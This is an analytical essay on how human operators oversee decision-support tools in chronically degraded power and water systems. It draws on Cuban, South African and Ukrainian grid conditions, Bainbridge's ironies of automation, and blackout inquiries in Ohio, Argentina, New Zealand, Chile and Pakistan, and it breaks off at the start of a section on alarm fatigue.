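# Human oversight of AI decision support in persistently degraded infrastructure systems

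## What changes when a power or water system is never in its normal state

Decision support is software that forecasts, ranks, warns or recommends while a person decides. Power and water utilities use it in their control rooms, and some newer tools rely on machine learning. Oversight means that a person can understand, check, override or stop what the software advises. This is hard to maintain even in a well-run utility. In a persistently degraded system, which runs outside its design conditions for months or years, operators must judge the advice while working with worn equipment, doubtful measurements and too few colleagues.

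Cuba's grid is a current example. *Cuba Faces Severe Power Outages as November Begins* (Flores, 2026) reports that the national utility forecast a peak shortfall of 1,922 megawatts (MW) for 2 November 2026, with only 958 MW available. The utility closes such gaps by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that demand matches the available supply. When the cuts rotate among groups of customers, they are called rolling blackouts.

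### A shift at the dispatch office

In the dispatch office of Ciego de Ávila, a province in central Cuba, six men watch screens around the clock. During the rolling blackouts, a journalist visited them for the provincial government's article *The dedication and “anti-task” of a company*. The office had sorted most customers into two blocks that alternated between three and a half hours with power and three and a half without. At each changeover, a dispatcher opened and closed every circuit by hand, keeping the total load within what available generation could supply. This took 30 to 40 minutes. When the province was 90 MW short, the office could not power even half of it at once.

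Most calls came from customers whose circuit had been restored late. The company's call centre answered 106,680 calls in one October and lost nearly 11,000 more. Executives stayed close to the office to explain the delays, and the manager, Carlos Luis Arencibia Fernández, had not slept eight hours in a row for more than 14 months. In this account, the dispatcher follows a rota to decide which circuit to restore next and adjusts it as the available megawatts change, with no recommendations from software.

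Mining Weekly's *Inside Eskom National Control amid peak within peak* describes the evening of 25 July 2013 in the control room of Eskom, South Africa's state utility. Six engineers and technicians on a 12-hour shift faced a video wall with a block for every generating unit. Some blocks were cyan, which meant that digital communications with those stations had broken down and staff had to confirm their output offline. Demand passed 32,000 MW at 17:27 and the frequency began to fall. By 17:55 demand was above 34,100 MW, against nearly 34,500 MW of capacity with all the diesel turbines and pumped-storage units running. Large industrial users began switching off at 18:00, and by 18:01 demand was back below 33,900 MW, though the system operator's general manager warned that the danger would last a few hours more.

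When the margin ran out, an alert went to six regional control rooms and from there to the municipalities, according to TimesLIVE's *Inside the belly of the beast* (2015). The centre's manager, Al'Louise van Deventer, could also ask big manufacturers and mines to reduce their load.

### From the sensor to the advice

Control room operators keep supply and demand in balance and equipment within its limits. On a power grid, frequency indicates whether supply and demand are balanced. South Africa's grid runs at 50 hertz when generation matches demand, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds generation. Water system operators monitor tank levels, pressures and pumps instead, and they have some time to respond to a shortfall because a full tank can meet demand for hours.

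The measurements reach the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries commands back to the equipment. A sensor at a substation or pumping station takes a reading, and a small computer on the site sends it over a radio, fibre or mobile link to a server in the control room. The server displays the reading and raises an alarm if it crosses a set limit. Engineers call these automatic readings telemetry. Any part of this system can fail, and the failure may be hard to see because a screen can keep displaying the last value it received.

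Operators also use SCADA to check other information. At ANDE, Paraguay's state electricity utility, a dispatcher who receives a report that a feeder is out must confirm it from the SCADA alarms and signals.

Decision support uses the same data, most familiarly to forecast demand. *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*, from Britain's grid operator NESO, describes a team that forecasts demand more than 24 hours ahead so that the control room can schedule generation to match. Forecasts are sometimes wrong. During South Africa's load shedding, Eskom reported an evening peak of 33.4 gigawatts (GW), higher than it had forecast (TechCentral, 2023).

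Other tools help operators deal with current problems or anticipate new ones. Alarm ranking sorts incoming alarms by urgency, which matters most in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. Fault diagnosis uses the pattern of alarms and readings to infer which equipment has failed. Maintenance tools estimate which pump, boiler or transformer is most likely to fail next, and therefore where a small crew should go first.

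The most ambitious tools recommend an action, such as switching a line, turning up a generator or disconnecting a group of customers, but they are still uncommon. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers in the control rooms of the French grid operator RTE mostly explored remedies by hand and tested them in a simulator. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues later found similarly heavy use of simulation and little access to automated assistants. They propose an assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and learn from the operator's feedback.

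### Four parts that feed one another

Persistent degradation has four parts: short supply, deferred maintenance, missing or wrong telemetry, and too few staff.

In January 2015, Eskom's chief executive, Tshediso Matona, told reporters that "keeping the lights on" had pushed proactive maintenance aside (SAnews, *Load shedding still a reality for SA*, 2015). Some plants were running below capacity because of worn parts, and Eskom had no time to replace them. The lost output deepened the shortage, which left no time for the next repairs either. A month later, TimesLIVE reported that the control centre normally needed a reserve of 2,000 MW, but after years of insufficient maintenance it needed 5,000 MW to take plants out for repair.

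Cuba is further along the same path. Major maintenance at Antonio Guiteras, the country's largest power plant, had waited almost a decade, according to OnCuba News. Diario de Cuba's *Con diez termoeléctricas fuera de servicio* (2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 ten of the island's 16 thermal units were out for breakdown or maintenance, leaving 1,035 MW to meet a demand of 3,050 MW. A month later, two days after the whole national grid collapsed, the deficit reached a record 2,341 MW, according to Diario de Cuba's *El sistema eléctrico en Cuba pende de un hilo* (2026). Breakdowns were continuing in late November, when a unit at the Renté plant made an emergency shutdown (Garcia, *Cuba Faces Increased Power Outages with Another Generator Out of Service*, 2026).

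Telemetry suffers because sensors, radio links and their batteries need upkeep and electricity. Control rooms can also lose power. One Ukrainian distribution company in the DTEK group installed its own battery and solar plant to keep its dispatch centre working through the winter of 2025–26, according to *Energy Independence in Action* (2026). Some equipment has no remote control, and DTEK has told customers that crews must travel to it and switch it by hand, which can take up to 30 minutes. This leaves the crews less time for repairs.

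Staff shortages then worsen the earlier problems, because fewer and more tired people inspect and repair less and recalibrate fewer sensors. In UNDP's *Bringing light to people against all odds*, a Ukrainian energy worker recalled working 24 hours on and 24 hours off after the invasion of February 2022. Utilities themselves have documented the loop between supply and maintenance well. The evidence for the links through telemetry and staffing comes from single cases and engineering common sense, and these links surely vary in strength. Ukraine's grid also degraded more from bombardment than from neglect.

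When a power grid is persistently degraded, the water system can be too, because pumps need electricity. During a "maximum blackout" in Ciego de Ávila in March 2026, only hospitals and the main water pumping stations had power, according to CiberCuba's *Ciego de Ávila has been under "maximum blackout" since Monday* (2026).

In a single emergency, even a severe one, staff can work a double shift, managers can postpone an inspection, and everyone can put up with bad data for a night, because they can catch up once the system returns to normal. Under persistent degradation, the backlog keeps growing. South Africa had power cuts on 335 days of 2023, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), so an operator or a forecasting model had 30 days of uninterrupted supply to learn from that year. Alarm limits, written procedures and training data mostly describe the normal state. The result is a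 lasting distribution shift, which is researchers' term for a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it.

Persistent degradation is not always permanent. *Once unthinkable* (Patel, 2026) reported that by 16 November 2026 South Africa had gone 546 days without load shedding.

### What a person needs in order to oversee

If the office in Ciego de Ávila acquired a tool that recommended which circuit to cut or restore next, a dispatcher overseeing it would need time, skill, trustworthy information, authority and a workable alternative to the tool's advice.

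When supply is short, operators have less time to check advice, because many deadlines that are loose with ample reserves become tight. Mussi and colleagues use the idea of a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will trip in 20 minutes and a remedy takes 15, the operator has five minutes to examine the advice. When consumption in Ukraine is about to exceed supply, the national dispatcher orders regional companies to cut a stated number of megawatts within 15 minutes, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. DTEK's dispatchers need up to 30 minutes to recalculate an ordinary outage schedule without errors. These figures come from different procedures, but a person who needs 30 minutes to work out a schedule will not thoroughly check a recommended one in 15. South African cities had the same problem one Saturday night, when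 the load-shedding stages changed faster than they could follow. TechCentral estimated that Eskom lost between 1 and 2 GW within an hour and then recovered almost 1 GW in 30 minutes.

Understaffing also leaves operators less time, but the loss of skill is more serious. Marot and colleagues note that an operator can need months of training and manual study to learn an unfamiliar part of a grid. A control room that cannot fill its shifts will struggle to release anyone for that, and when an experienced dispatcher leaves, the room loses the knowledge needed to recognize an odd recommendation.

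Bad telemetry makes it harder for operators to check an AI tool's recommendations, because the operator and the tool usually rely on the same measurements. If a failed sensor shows a closed breaker as open, the recommendation and the operator's screen will agree and both be wrong. Checking the recommendation then requires a second source, such as calling the station or sending a crew to look, and staff shortages make that slow.

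The effect on dispatchers' authority is less obvious, since worn-out equipment does not remove it. Shortage seems to turn switching into rationing, and other authorities then get involved. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy says the grid operator sets how much each region must cut, while distribution companies draw up the schedules and coordinate them with the regional military administrations. In Ciego de Ávila, the Communist Party instructed that only hospitals and dairies should have priority. A dispatcher who thinks a recommended cut is unwise may be technically right but lack the authority to choose another neighbourhood. Thin staffing makes this worse if nobody senior is on shift to approve an exception.

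An operator can reject advice to cut a circuit only if there is another workable option. That option disappears when supply is short and overdue maintenance has used up the spare equipment. 14ymedio's *Ciego De Ávila, Cuba, Suffers Power Cuts Lasting up to 24 Hours* (2025) reports that the cuts in November 2025 reached even the priority circuits. According to CiberCuba, a company official said the "maximum blackout" of the following March made a stable rotation of cuts practically impossible. The fallback for when a tool or its data fail is limited too, because switching by hand requires staff and working equipment.

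### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of why supervising automation is hard, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are the hard cases, and the operator no longer handles the easy ones that used to provide practice. Manual skill fades with disuse, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing the results. They also carry a running picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build this picture, but someone who must step in suddenly does not have it. The person therefore takes over when something is already wrong, needs more skill and a lighter workload than average,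 and probably has neither.

Watching the automation instead of running the plant does not solve this. People cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no one can verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called such checking an "impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to fail obviously, and any computer whose decisions a person must check to work by methods and at a pace that the person can follow.

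Bainbridge's argument about lost practice fits a degraded system poorly, at least at first. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who face frequent alarms all day get plenty of experience, and a dispatcher who switches circuits by hand at every rotation also gets regular practice. If the utility then hands the rotation to software, those skills can begin to decay, and there is little time or money for simulator training. Bainbridge's argument about checking does fit well. It cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An understaffed control room has the least capacity for that extra work. Faulty telemetry also makes a tool's failures harder to notice, because advice based on a stale reading can look ordinary.

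Marot and colleagues apply the argument to AI and count over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging risks for control rooms. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, objects to treating human variability mainly as a liability and argues that few of the usual remedies would work without that variability. The rota in Ciego de Ávila is a small example of this, since it works only because people keep adjusting it.

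### Following advice, rejecting it, and the evidence on both

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to overreliance, but it does no harm when the advice happens to be good. Overreliance can also occur without the bias. For example, a dispatcher with four minutes, one dead sensor and no spare generator may look for evidence, find none, and follow a bad recommendation.

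Identifying overreliance or underreliance requires knowing whether the advice was right, which is often impossible to establish in operation. If an operator sheds 50 MW on a tool's recommendation and the grid holds, nobody learns whether it would have held without the shedding. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. This could have been underreliance or a sound judgement that the automatic controller was poor.

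Experiments avoid the difficulty because the researcher decides in advance which advice is wrong, but the task is artificial and the participants have often never run a grid. Tests of models can measure how forecasts deteriorate when data are missing, but they don't include the operator. Incident investigations reconstruct real decisions in detail, but because they start from disasters, they omit cases where an operator caught the error. Alarm records also cover ordinary operation, though they don't show what operators were thinking. Field studies of control rooms and reports on AI tools in use address the question most directly, but they are the scarcest sources.

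Most of this evidence concerns conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than machine learning. The findings about fatigue, time pressure and lost practice probably apply to machine learning too, because they concern people, but the findings about how operators spot faults are less safe to apply. An engineer can read a fixed alarm threshold and see why it misfired, whereas a learned model can return a plausible number for conditions absent from its training data. Mussi and colleagues, who want people and AI in control rooms to learn from each other, acknowledge that real-world examples of this remain limited, and their own cases come from well-resourced European networks.

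## Incident investigations of failed grid automation

Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously. Blackout inquiries are the most detailed record of what happens when it fails without obvious signs, because investigators can compare phone recordings and computer logs with the electrical measurements to work out what people knew at each minute. The five cases, from Ohio, Argentina, New Zealand, Chile and Pakistan, involve quite different equipment. None of the tools that failed was a learned model, and strictly speaking, only the New Zealand tool was decision support. The others matter because decision support depends on the same alarms, network models and telemetry.

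### Ohio, August 2003: the alarms stop

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northern Ohio and spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. FirstEnergy, the local utility, ran its grid with an energy management system that combined SCADA with software for alarms, generation control and analysis. Nobody can watch every switch and voltage on a large grid at once, so the operators relied on alarms to notice changes and, in practice, took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

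Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing a single event. New data built up behind it and overflowed its buffers, and no more alarms reached the operators, although the rest of the system still collected valid measurements. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled program transferred to it with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's IT staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, although the alarm program was still frozen, and the IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

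FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that its alarm system had failed. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical analysis of the event, the operators would have spent at least 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54, unaware that the alarms had stopped, even if the IT staff had told them about the servers and tested everything after the restart.

Meanwhile three 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected: Harding–Chamberlin at 15:05, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and Harding–Chamberlin was at only 44 per cent. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

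The operators' other instruments were little help. Their screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds but at times took up to 59. Strip charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The room also lacked the wall map that many control rooms have, which might have shown which lines were out of service.

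FirstEnergy's operators still received warnings by telephone after their alarms failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, rang to say that the Star–South Canton line had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but the operators had no record of it. AEP rang again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the substation, and the operator replied that without an alarm there was no sign of a problem. From about 15:35 power plants and other control centres called about voltage spikes and fault recorders that had triggered. The operators began to think that something was wrong, but on another utility's system. One of them told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

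By about 15:46, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to understand the danger. At that point, only cutting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. Nobody cut any load, and at 16:06 the Sammis–Star line failed and the collapse became uncontrollable.

MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, was a second check and should have caught this earlier. It used a state estimator, a program that fits measurements to a model of the network to calculate how power is flowing. Around midday the estimator gave a bad result, and an analyst switched off the timer that ran it every five minutes while looking for the fault. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not find a solution,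 because its model listed a line as in service when it had tripped at 14:02. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the final collapse began.

The joint US-Canadian investigators blamed poor awareness of the grid's condition, poor understanding of its weaknesses, neglected tree trimming and weak diagnostic support from the coordinators. They also found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared clues. One key operator sat across the hall from the others, each operator kept a handwritten log, and none had trained for emergencies on a simulator.

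Automation bias seems a fair description of the 15:19 call, in which the operator trusted the absence of an alarm over a person with evidence from the site. The alarm program had failed before, so there was some reason to doubt it, although this kind of failure was new to the IT staff. It is less clear how far the case applies to a degraded control room. Where alarms arrive all day, operators would probably notice an hour and a half of complete silence, but they might not notice the loss of alarms from one district.

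### Argentina, June 2019: a bypass and an unprepared protection scheme

On 16 June 2019, a short circuit on one line led to a blackout across Argentina and Uruguay. Tens of millions of people lost power for over 12 hours, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Government blames firm's 'faulty reprogramming' for June 16 black-out* (2019).

The line belonged to a corridor that brings hydropower from the dams at Yacyretá and Salto Grande, and imports from Brazil, south towards Buenos Aires. If part of such a corridor trips, the remaining lines cannot carry all the power from the generators behind it, and those generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. An automatic scheme prevents this by disconnecting some of them within about a second. Transener, which runs Argentina's 500-kilovolt network, was responsible for the scheme.

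Two parallel lines ran south from the Colonia Elía substation, one to Campana and the other to Belgrano. On 18 April Transener took the Campana line out of service to move a tower that the river had come too close to. To keep Campana supplied, the company connected it to the Belgrano line with a bypass. One line now had three ends. The energy secretary's presentation to the Senate, Lopetegui's *Acerca del evento eléctrico del 16 de junio* (2019), gives this sequence for the morning of the failure:

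| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:06:24 | A short circuit trips the Colonia Elía–Belgrano line, which is carrying 1,650 MW |
| 07:06:25 | The scheme should disconnect 1,200 MW of generation, but no signal reaches the generators |
| 07:06:26 | Yacyretá and Salto Grande fall out of step; the northeast and Uruguay separate, and the rest of Argentina loses 3,200 MW |
| 07:06:24–30 | Distributors' automatic relays cut 1,500 MW less load than planned |
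| 07:06:30–36 | Several generators disconnect too early, removing another 1,500 MW |
| 07:06:54 | The remaining generators shut down to protect themselves |

No operator could have intervened in those 30 seconds, as Lopetegui said at the hearing recorded in Senado de la Nación's *Reunión de la Comisión de Minería, Energía y Combustibles* (2019). Any human oversight had to happen in the 59 days between the bypass and the short circuit. According to Lopetegui, Transener admitted that it had considered reprogramming the scheme for the new layout and decided this was unnecessary. The scheme still represented two lines. Nothing in the control room would have revealed this, because the corridor was operating within its limits and the scheme would not act until a line tripped.

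A course presentation, *blackout 2019* (Guardiani and Polo, 2024), gives another account of the same second. It summarises an investigation that the University of Buenos Aires carried out for the electricity regulator, ENRE. In this account, the settings did cover the bypass, but engineers had wrongly assumed that all three ends of the line would open at practically the same moment. They expected the signal from Colonia Elía and Belgrano to take priority and disconnect 1,200 MW, and the controller to ignore the signal from Campana, to which they had assigned no disconnection.

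Campana opened first. The controller received its signal, disconnected nothing, and then blocked all further signals for 20 seconds, as designed, to avoid overreacting. The signal for 1,200 MW arrived about 800 milliseconds later and was blocked. Guardiani and Polo conclude that the scheme operated as programmed but not as expected.

If nobody changed the settings, a checklist for network changes could have caught the omission. If engineers changed them on a mistaken assumption, the same checklist would have been marked complete, and only a test in which the ends opened at different moments would have revealed the error. I lean towards the second account because it explains the missing signal in more detail, but it is secondhand, and Lopetegui's came only 17 days after the blackout and was explicitly preliminary. ENRE eventually fined Transener 31.87 million pesos for "negligent action",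 according to Runrún Eléctrico's *ENRE devuelve a CALF $ 645 mil por su accionar* (2021).

Transener's scheme started the collapse but did not make it total. Lopetegui quotes specialists from the University of La Plata who judged that the rest of the country would have avoided collapse if the generators had stayed connected and the distributors had cut the planned load. Preliminary figures showed that 69 of 74 distributors had cut too little and that five of about 105 large generating units had disconnected too early. Lopetegui told senators that these faults had gone undetected because the grid had never had such a large imbalance.

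### New Zealand, August 2021: wrong numbers during a shortage

New Zealand's "load shed and restore" tool is the closest of the five to software that a dispatcher in a chronic shortage might use. Transpower, the national system operator, uses it to share out cuts fairly. Staff enter how much load must be cut and which regions and companies are involved. The tool calculates a limit in megawatts for each local distributor and each large customer connected directly to the grid, and Transpower sends these limits in a demand allocation notice.

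The regulator, the Electricity Authority, examined the tool in its *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021). The evening of 9 August was one of the coldest of the year. Transpower issued a grid emergency notice at 17:10. Just after 18:00, weed blocked the water intakes of the Tokaanu hydro station, cutting generation by 124 MW, and falling wind later cut it slightly further. By 18:47 all available generation was running, reserves were too low, and the generator responsible for keeping the frequency steady was at its maximum. Transpower told every distributor to reduce load by 1 per cent.

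They managed this in six minutes and went further, reducing load by about 3 per cent by 19:08. The allocation notice still went out a minute later, with requests to some companies for another 236 MW in total.

#### Two errors, one of them four years old

For a national event, the tool divides the cuts in proportion to each party's annual consumption. Someone in Transpower's IT teams had to run a script by hand to load the historical data, and nobody had done so since 2017. Staff discovered this earlier in 2021 and wrote an update script, but it contained errors, the data did not load properly, and nobody checked.

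The second error happened on the night of the incident. After the first run, control room staff noticed that industrial loads were distorting the allocation and tried to exclude them. They did not know the tool well, and they removed some industrial customers from the list of recipients but left those customers' expected demand in the total.

In a simplified example, four customers of equal size have to cut 100 MW between them, or 25 MW each. If someone deletes one customer from the list but leaves the total at 100 MW, the tool assigns the other three cuts of about 33 MW each. The results look complete and precise, and the Electricity Authority concluded that the coordinator on duty could not have seen the mistake. The written procedure included a step called "sanity check results" but gave no guidance on what to look for.

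#### How people noticed

The distributors receiving the instructions found the problem because they had their own meters. At 19:22 control room staff heard that Northpower had a limit of 207.7 MW but was using only 165 MW. Wellington Electricity questioned an instruction to cut load from 551 MW to 430 MW, and Unison questioned one to cut from 298 MW to 192 MW. Staff told both to hold off. By 19:38 they had told their managers that actual load was well below the allocated total. They tried the tool again, but at 20:03 they abandoned it for a cruder instruction to restore 5 per cent of current load. The emergency ended at 21:01.

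Twenty-nine minutes is quick, but not every distributor benefited. Queries went through Transpower's regional switching centres, which passed on only some of them, and nobody told all the recipients to wait.

WEL Networks, in Hamilton, suffered most. *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021* (2021), which the energy minister ordered from the business ministry (MBIE), reports that by 18:00 WEL had already switched off all the hot water cylinders it could control remotely. To meet the 1 per cent request, it disconnected 1,372 households. When the faulty notice arrived, WEL questioned it, then complied and disconnected another 16,379 households for between 32 and 72 minutes. When Transpower later corrected the errors and reran the calculation, WEL's new limit was higher than its demand had been before the cuts, so it had not needed to disconnect those households.

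Automation bias does little to explain this overreliance, because WEL doubted the number. Distributors had the best information for checking the tool's output, but it reached them as an instruction from the system operator, and they had the least authority to reject it. They also told the Electricity Authority that they knew too little about the notice's purpose to identify errors in it.

#### Why rare use mattered

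Transpower had used the tool for more than 14 years, including about a dozen times in the previous 12 months. Those were all local events involving a few companies in one region. The 9 August event was the first wide-area one outside simulator training. The local events seem not to have used the national calculation based on annual consumption, so a year of apparently good service was no evidence that this calculation worked. Tests after software updates had established only that the tool still produced results. Unfamiliarity also explains why staff correctly identified the industrial loads as a problem but only partly corrected it.

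MBIE called the household disconnections "entirely avoidable". It estimated that distributors still had 112 MW of hot water heating that they could have switched off instead, but the control room had no live view of it. It also praised the operators, whose actions kept the frequency from falling far enough for relays to cut 16 per cent of the country's load automatically.

A utility that sheds load every day would probably discover a wrong allocation within days, and its staff would be familiar with the tool. Rare use is therefore less of a concern for load shedding in Cuba than it was in New Zealand. It could be a serious concern for tools that restart the entire grid, or for tools built for normal conditions that the utility has not seen in years. The failure to check data loaded into the tool applies more directly to Cuba, because updating an old database is the kind of work that a short-staffed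 utility postpones.

### Chile and Pakistan: losing sight of the grid

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 began at 15:16, when protection equipment wrongly disconnected a major 500-kilovolt link between the north and the centre of the country. Power failed from Arica in the far north to Los Lagos in the south. A later failure is more instructive for oversight. The blackout cut supply to the site of one transmission company's main control centre, and the company was without its SCADA for hours while crews tried to restore the grid.

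Operators especially need SCADA when restoring a dead grid, because they must add generation and demand in small matching steps and see the result of each step before taking the next. Without it, they must rely on people at substations reading instruments to them over the phone. Monitoring that depends on the grid it monitors works well in normal operation but can fail in a blackout, when operators need it most. The DTEK company that gave its dispatch centre a battery and solar plant was protecting itself against the same dependence.

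Pakistan's power grid collapsed nationwide on 9 January 2021 and 23 January 2023, and a large partial collapse occurred in the south on 13 October 2022. The 2021 collapse started at 23:41 at the Guddu power station, where staff closed a circuit breaker after maintenance while the equipment was still connected to earth. The 2023 collapse started at 07:34 with swings in voltage and frequency in the south.

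Automation did not cause the error at Guddu, but the Pakistani case is relevant because of the conditions between collapses. SCADA covered only part of the grid, so the national control centre could not see all of it directly, and the authorities had still not carried out recommendations from earlier inquiries when the next collapse came. A missing measurement is safer than Ohio's flat-lined charts because the operator can see that it is missing. But an operator who has worked around the same gap for years may stop treating it as a reason for caution. I know of no inquiry that tested this.

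### Who could have noticed

The failures differ most in whether anything looked wrong. In Ohio, the alarm system had failed, so the screen showed no alarms, just as it would have if the grid were healthy. In Argentina, the fault stayed hidden for two months because the scheme was idle. In New Zealand, the tool produced numbers that anyone with the right meter could see were wrong, such as a limit for the country's aluminium smelter of nearly twice its usual consumption. Thousands of households still lost power, even though this kind of error is the easiest to oversee.

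When someone detected a failure, the evidence came from outside the failed tool. AEP had readings from its own end of the line, and New Zealand's distributors had their own load figures. Whether this evidence helped depended on how the control room responded to the caller. Transpower's staff had already noticed something odd in the allocation and took the queries seriously, while FirstEnergy's operators had noticed nothing and explained the calls away. A persistently degraded system has fewer such sources, since neighbouring control rooms may be just as short of working sensors and staff to make the call.

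Outdated descriptions of the grid are more common than the scope of any single inquiry would suggest. MISO's program modelled a tripped line as live. Transpower's tool lacked current consumption data. According to the official account, Argentina's scheme still had the grid layout from before the bypass. In all three cases, the software applied sound rules to an outdated description of the grid, which is a rule-based version of distribution shift.

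I think this mechanism carries over most strongly. A utility with overdue maintenance accumulates bypasses, borrowed transformers and supposedly temporary line outages that last a year. After each change, someone has to work out which automatic schemes and advisory tools still assume the old arrangement. Argentina's network company had two months to consider one such change on that corridor. The search would be even harder with a learned model, because the old layout is not written down anywhere in it.

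New Zealand, like Pakistan, had failed to learn from earlier incidents. The regulator's second review, the Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022), compared that evening with a load-shedding event in 2017 and an error in setting limits on a major link in 2018. In both earlier incidents, Transpower's staff had used tools incorrectly or inappropriately, and the company had given them too little training for emergencies. MBIE also noted that Transpower had not always acted on earlier findings. An operator short of engineers will presumably struggle more than the well-funded Transpower to apply such lessons, although its problems recur often enough to be harder to forget.

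### What incident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, so when they read a transcript of FirstEnergy's afternoon, AEP's first call stands out as the moment when someone should have acted. To the operator, it was one report about a line that had already reconnected, on a day that the staff considered fairly ordinary. The Electricity Authority acknowledged that better ways to handle 9 August were easy to see in hindsight, which Transpower's operators did not have. MBIE was also wary of hindsight, but still listed complacency as a contributing factor, mainly because people across the industry had described it so candidly.

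A larger gap is the lack of data on how often these schemes had to act and did so correctly. Argentina had used automatic generation disconnection for more than 40 years, and its 500-kilovolt lines fail about 60 times a year, according to Senado de la Nación, but neither figure provides that information. Nobody appears to have checked whether the allocations were right in the dozen local uses of New Zealand's tool. The cases therefore cannot establish a failure rate or whether operators would do better by trusting such tools less. A blackout inquiry is also unlikely to find underreliance that caused no blackout, such as a dispatcher ignoring a good recommendation and cutting off more customers than necessary.

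Official accounts can disagree, even on simple counts. The Electricity Authority said the faulty notice told seven recipients to reduce demand further, though its own list names eight, and thought that three had acted on it. MBIE counted eight recipients and said five had acted. The two also disagreed about why the notice existed. MBIE blamed a rule that required Transpower to share disconnections fairly among companies, and wanted it changed. The Electricity Authority replied in its review that the rule had not applied, because Transpower had asked for lower demand but never formally ordered disconnections.

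Some witnesses also had interests to protect. Lopetegui insisted that underinvestment had played no part in Argentina's blackout, and the state owned half of Transener. His claim has some support, since investment in the network had risen sharply and reserves at peak demand had grown from 1.5 per cent in 2016 to 10.3 per cent in 2018.

Those figures also show that most of these grids were far from chronic decline. New Zealand had plenty of fuel on 9 August and had not needed cuts on that scale since 1992. FirstEnergy had neglected tree trimming and was running alarm software last substantially updated in 1998, but its customers did not live with daily shortages. Only Pakistan, with years of routine load shedding, comes close to persistent degradation. Nigeria, whose grid has also collapsed repeatedly, would also come close. The cases are good evidence that these failures can happen and that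 capable staff can miss them, but they provide little evidence of how often they happen where sensors are already failing and shifts are already understaffed, or of what operators there have learned to distrust.

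## Alarm records and research on alarm fatigue

Alarm logs cover ordinary shifts as well as the failures that blackout inquiries examine. A log records when each alarm occurred and often when someone acknowledged it, but not whether anyone investigated. Most evidence on alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after many alarms that needed no action, therefore comes from experiments.

### How worn equipment multiplies alarms

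When a reading crosses its limit or a device changes state, such as a breaker opening, the SCADA server adds a line to the operator's alarm list, usually with a sound and a colour for its priority. The operator acknowledges the alarm, and the line stays until the condition clears. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, reserves the word "alarm" for an abnormal condition that needs operator action to avoid a consequence. The operator has to notice the alarm, find the cause, choose and carry out an action, and check whether it worked.

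Two settings, a deadband and a time delay, stop an alarm from repeating. If a tank's high-level alarm is set at 4.00 metres and the water stands at exactly that level, a one-centimetre wobble in the sensor reading will turn the alarm on and off. A deadband of five centimetres prevents this because the alarm then clears only when the reading falls below 3.95 metres. A time delay ignores any crossing of the limit that lasts less than a few seconds. But engineers choose both settings for a working sensor. If a loose connection makes the reading jump by ten centimetres, the alarm starts repeating.

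In 15 power plant projects carried out by Hollifield's employer, an alarm-management firm, chattering alarms made up 52 per cent of all alarm occurrences. In one 30-day record, two alarms went off about 48,000 times in total, accounting for half of all occurrences. Hollifield blames bad settings for most of this, so the figures don't measure neglected maintenance. Correcting a setting takes little work, but an engineer must have time to do it.

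Other alarms, called standing alarms, stay on for long periods. If a pump is waiting for parts, its alarm can stay on the list until they arrive, even if that takes a year. The operator may be unable to distinguish a new fault on that pump from the old one. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, gives an average of 65 standing alarms in the power industry, against a recommended nine.

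Alarms also arrive in bursts when many devices report at once. At OG&E, an electric utility in Oklahoma, losing communications often causes one type of switch to send too many reports. Rolling blackouts probably have a similar effect, since field devices without working batteries lose power, restart and report their state again. In Ciego de Ávila, with its three-and-a-half-hour rotation, that could happen several times a day. This is an inference from how the equipment works, and the OG&E record covers only lost communications and weather.

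A fourth problem is that an alarm can be accurate but leave the operator with nothing to do. When supply is short for months, a low-voltage alarm can be correct all evening while the operator has no way to raise the voltage, so by Hollifield's definition it is no longer an alarm. Some control systems can switch to different limits when the plant changes state, which would help, but somebody has to define the degraded state first and keep the definition current. A relaxed limit can also hide further deterioration.

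### Milford Haven and the benchmarks that followed

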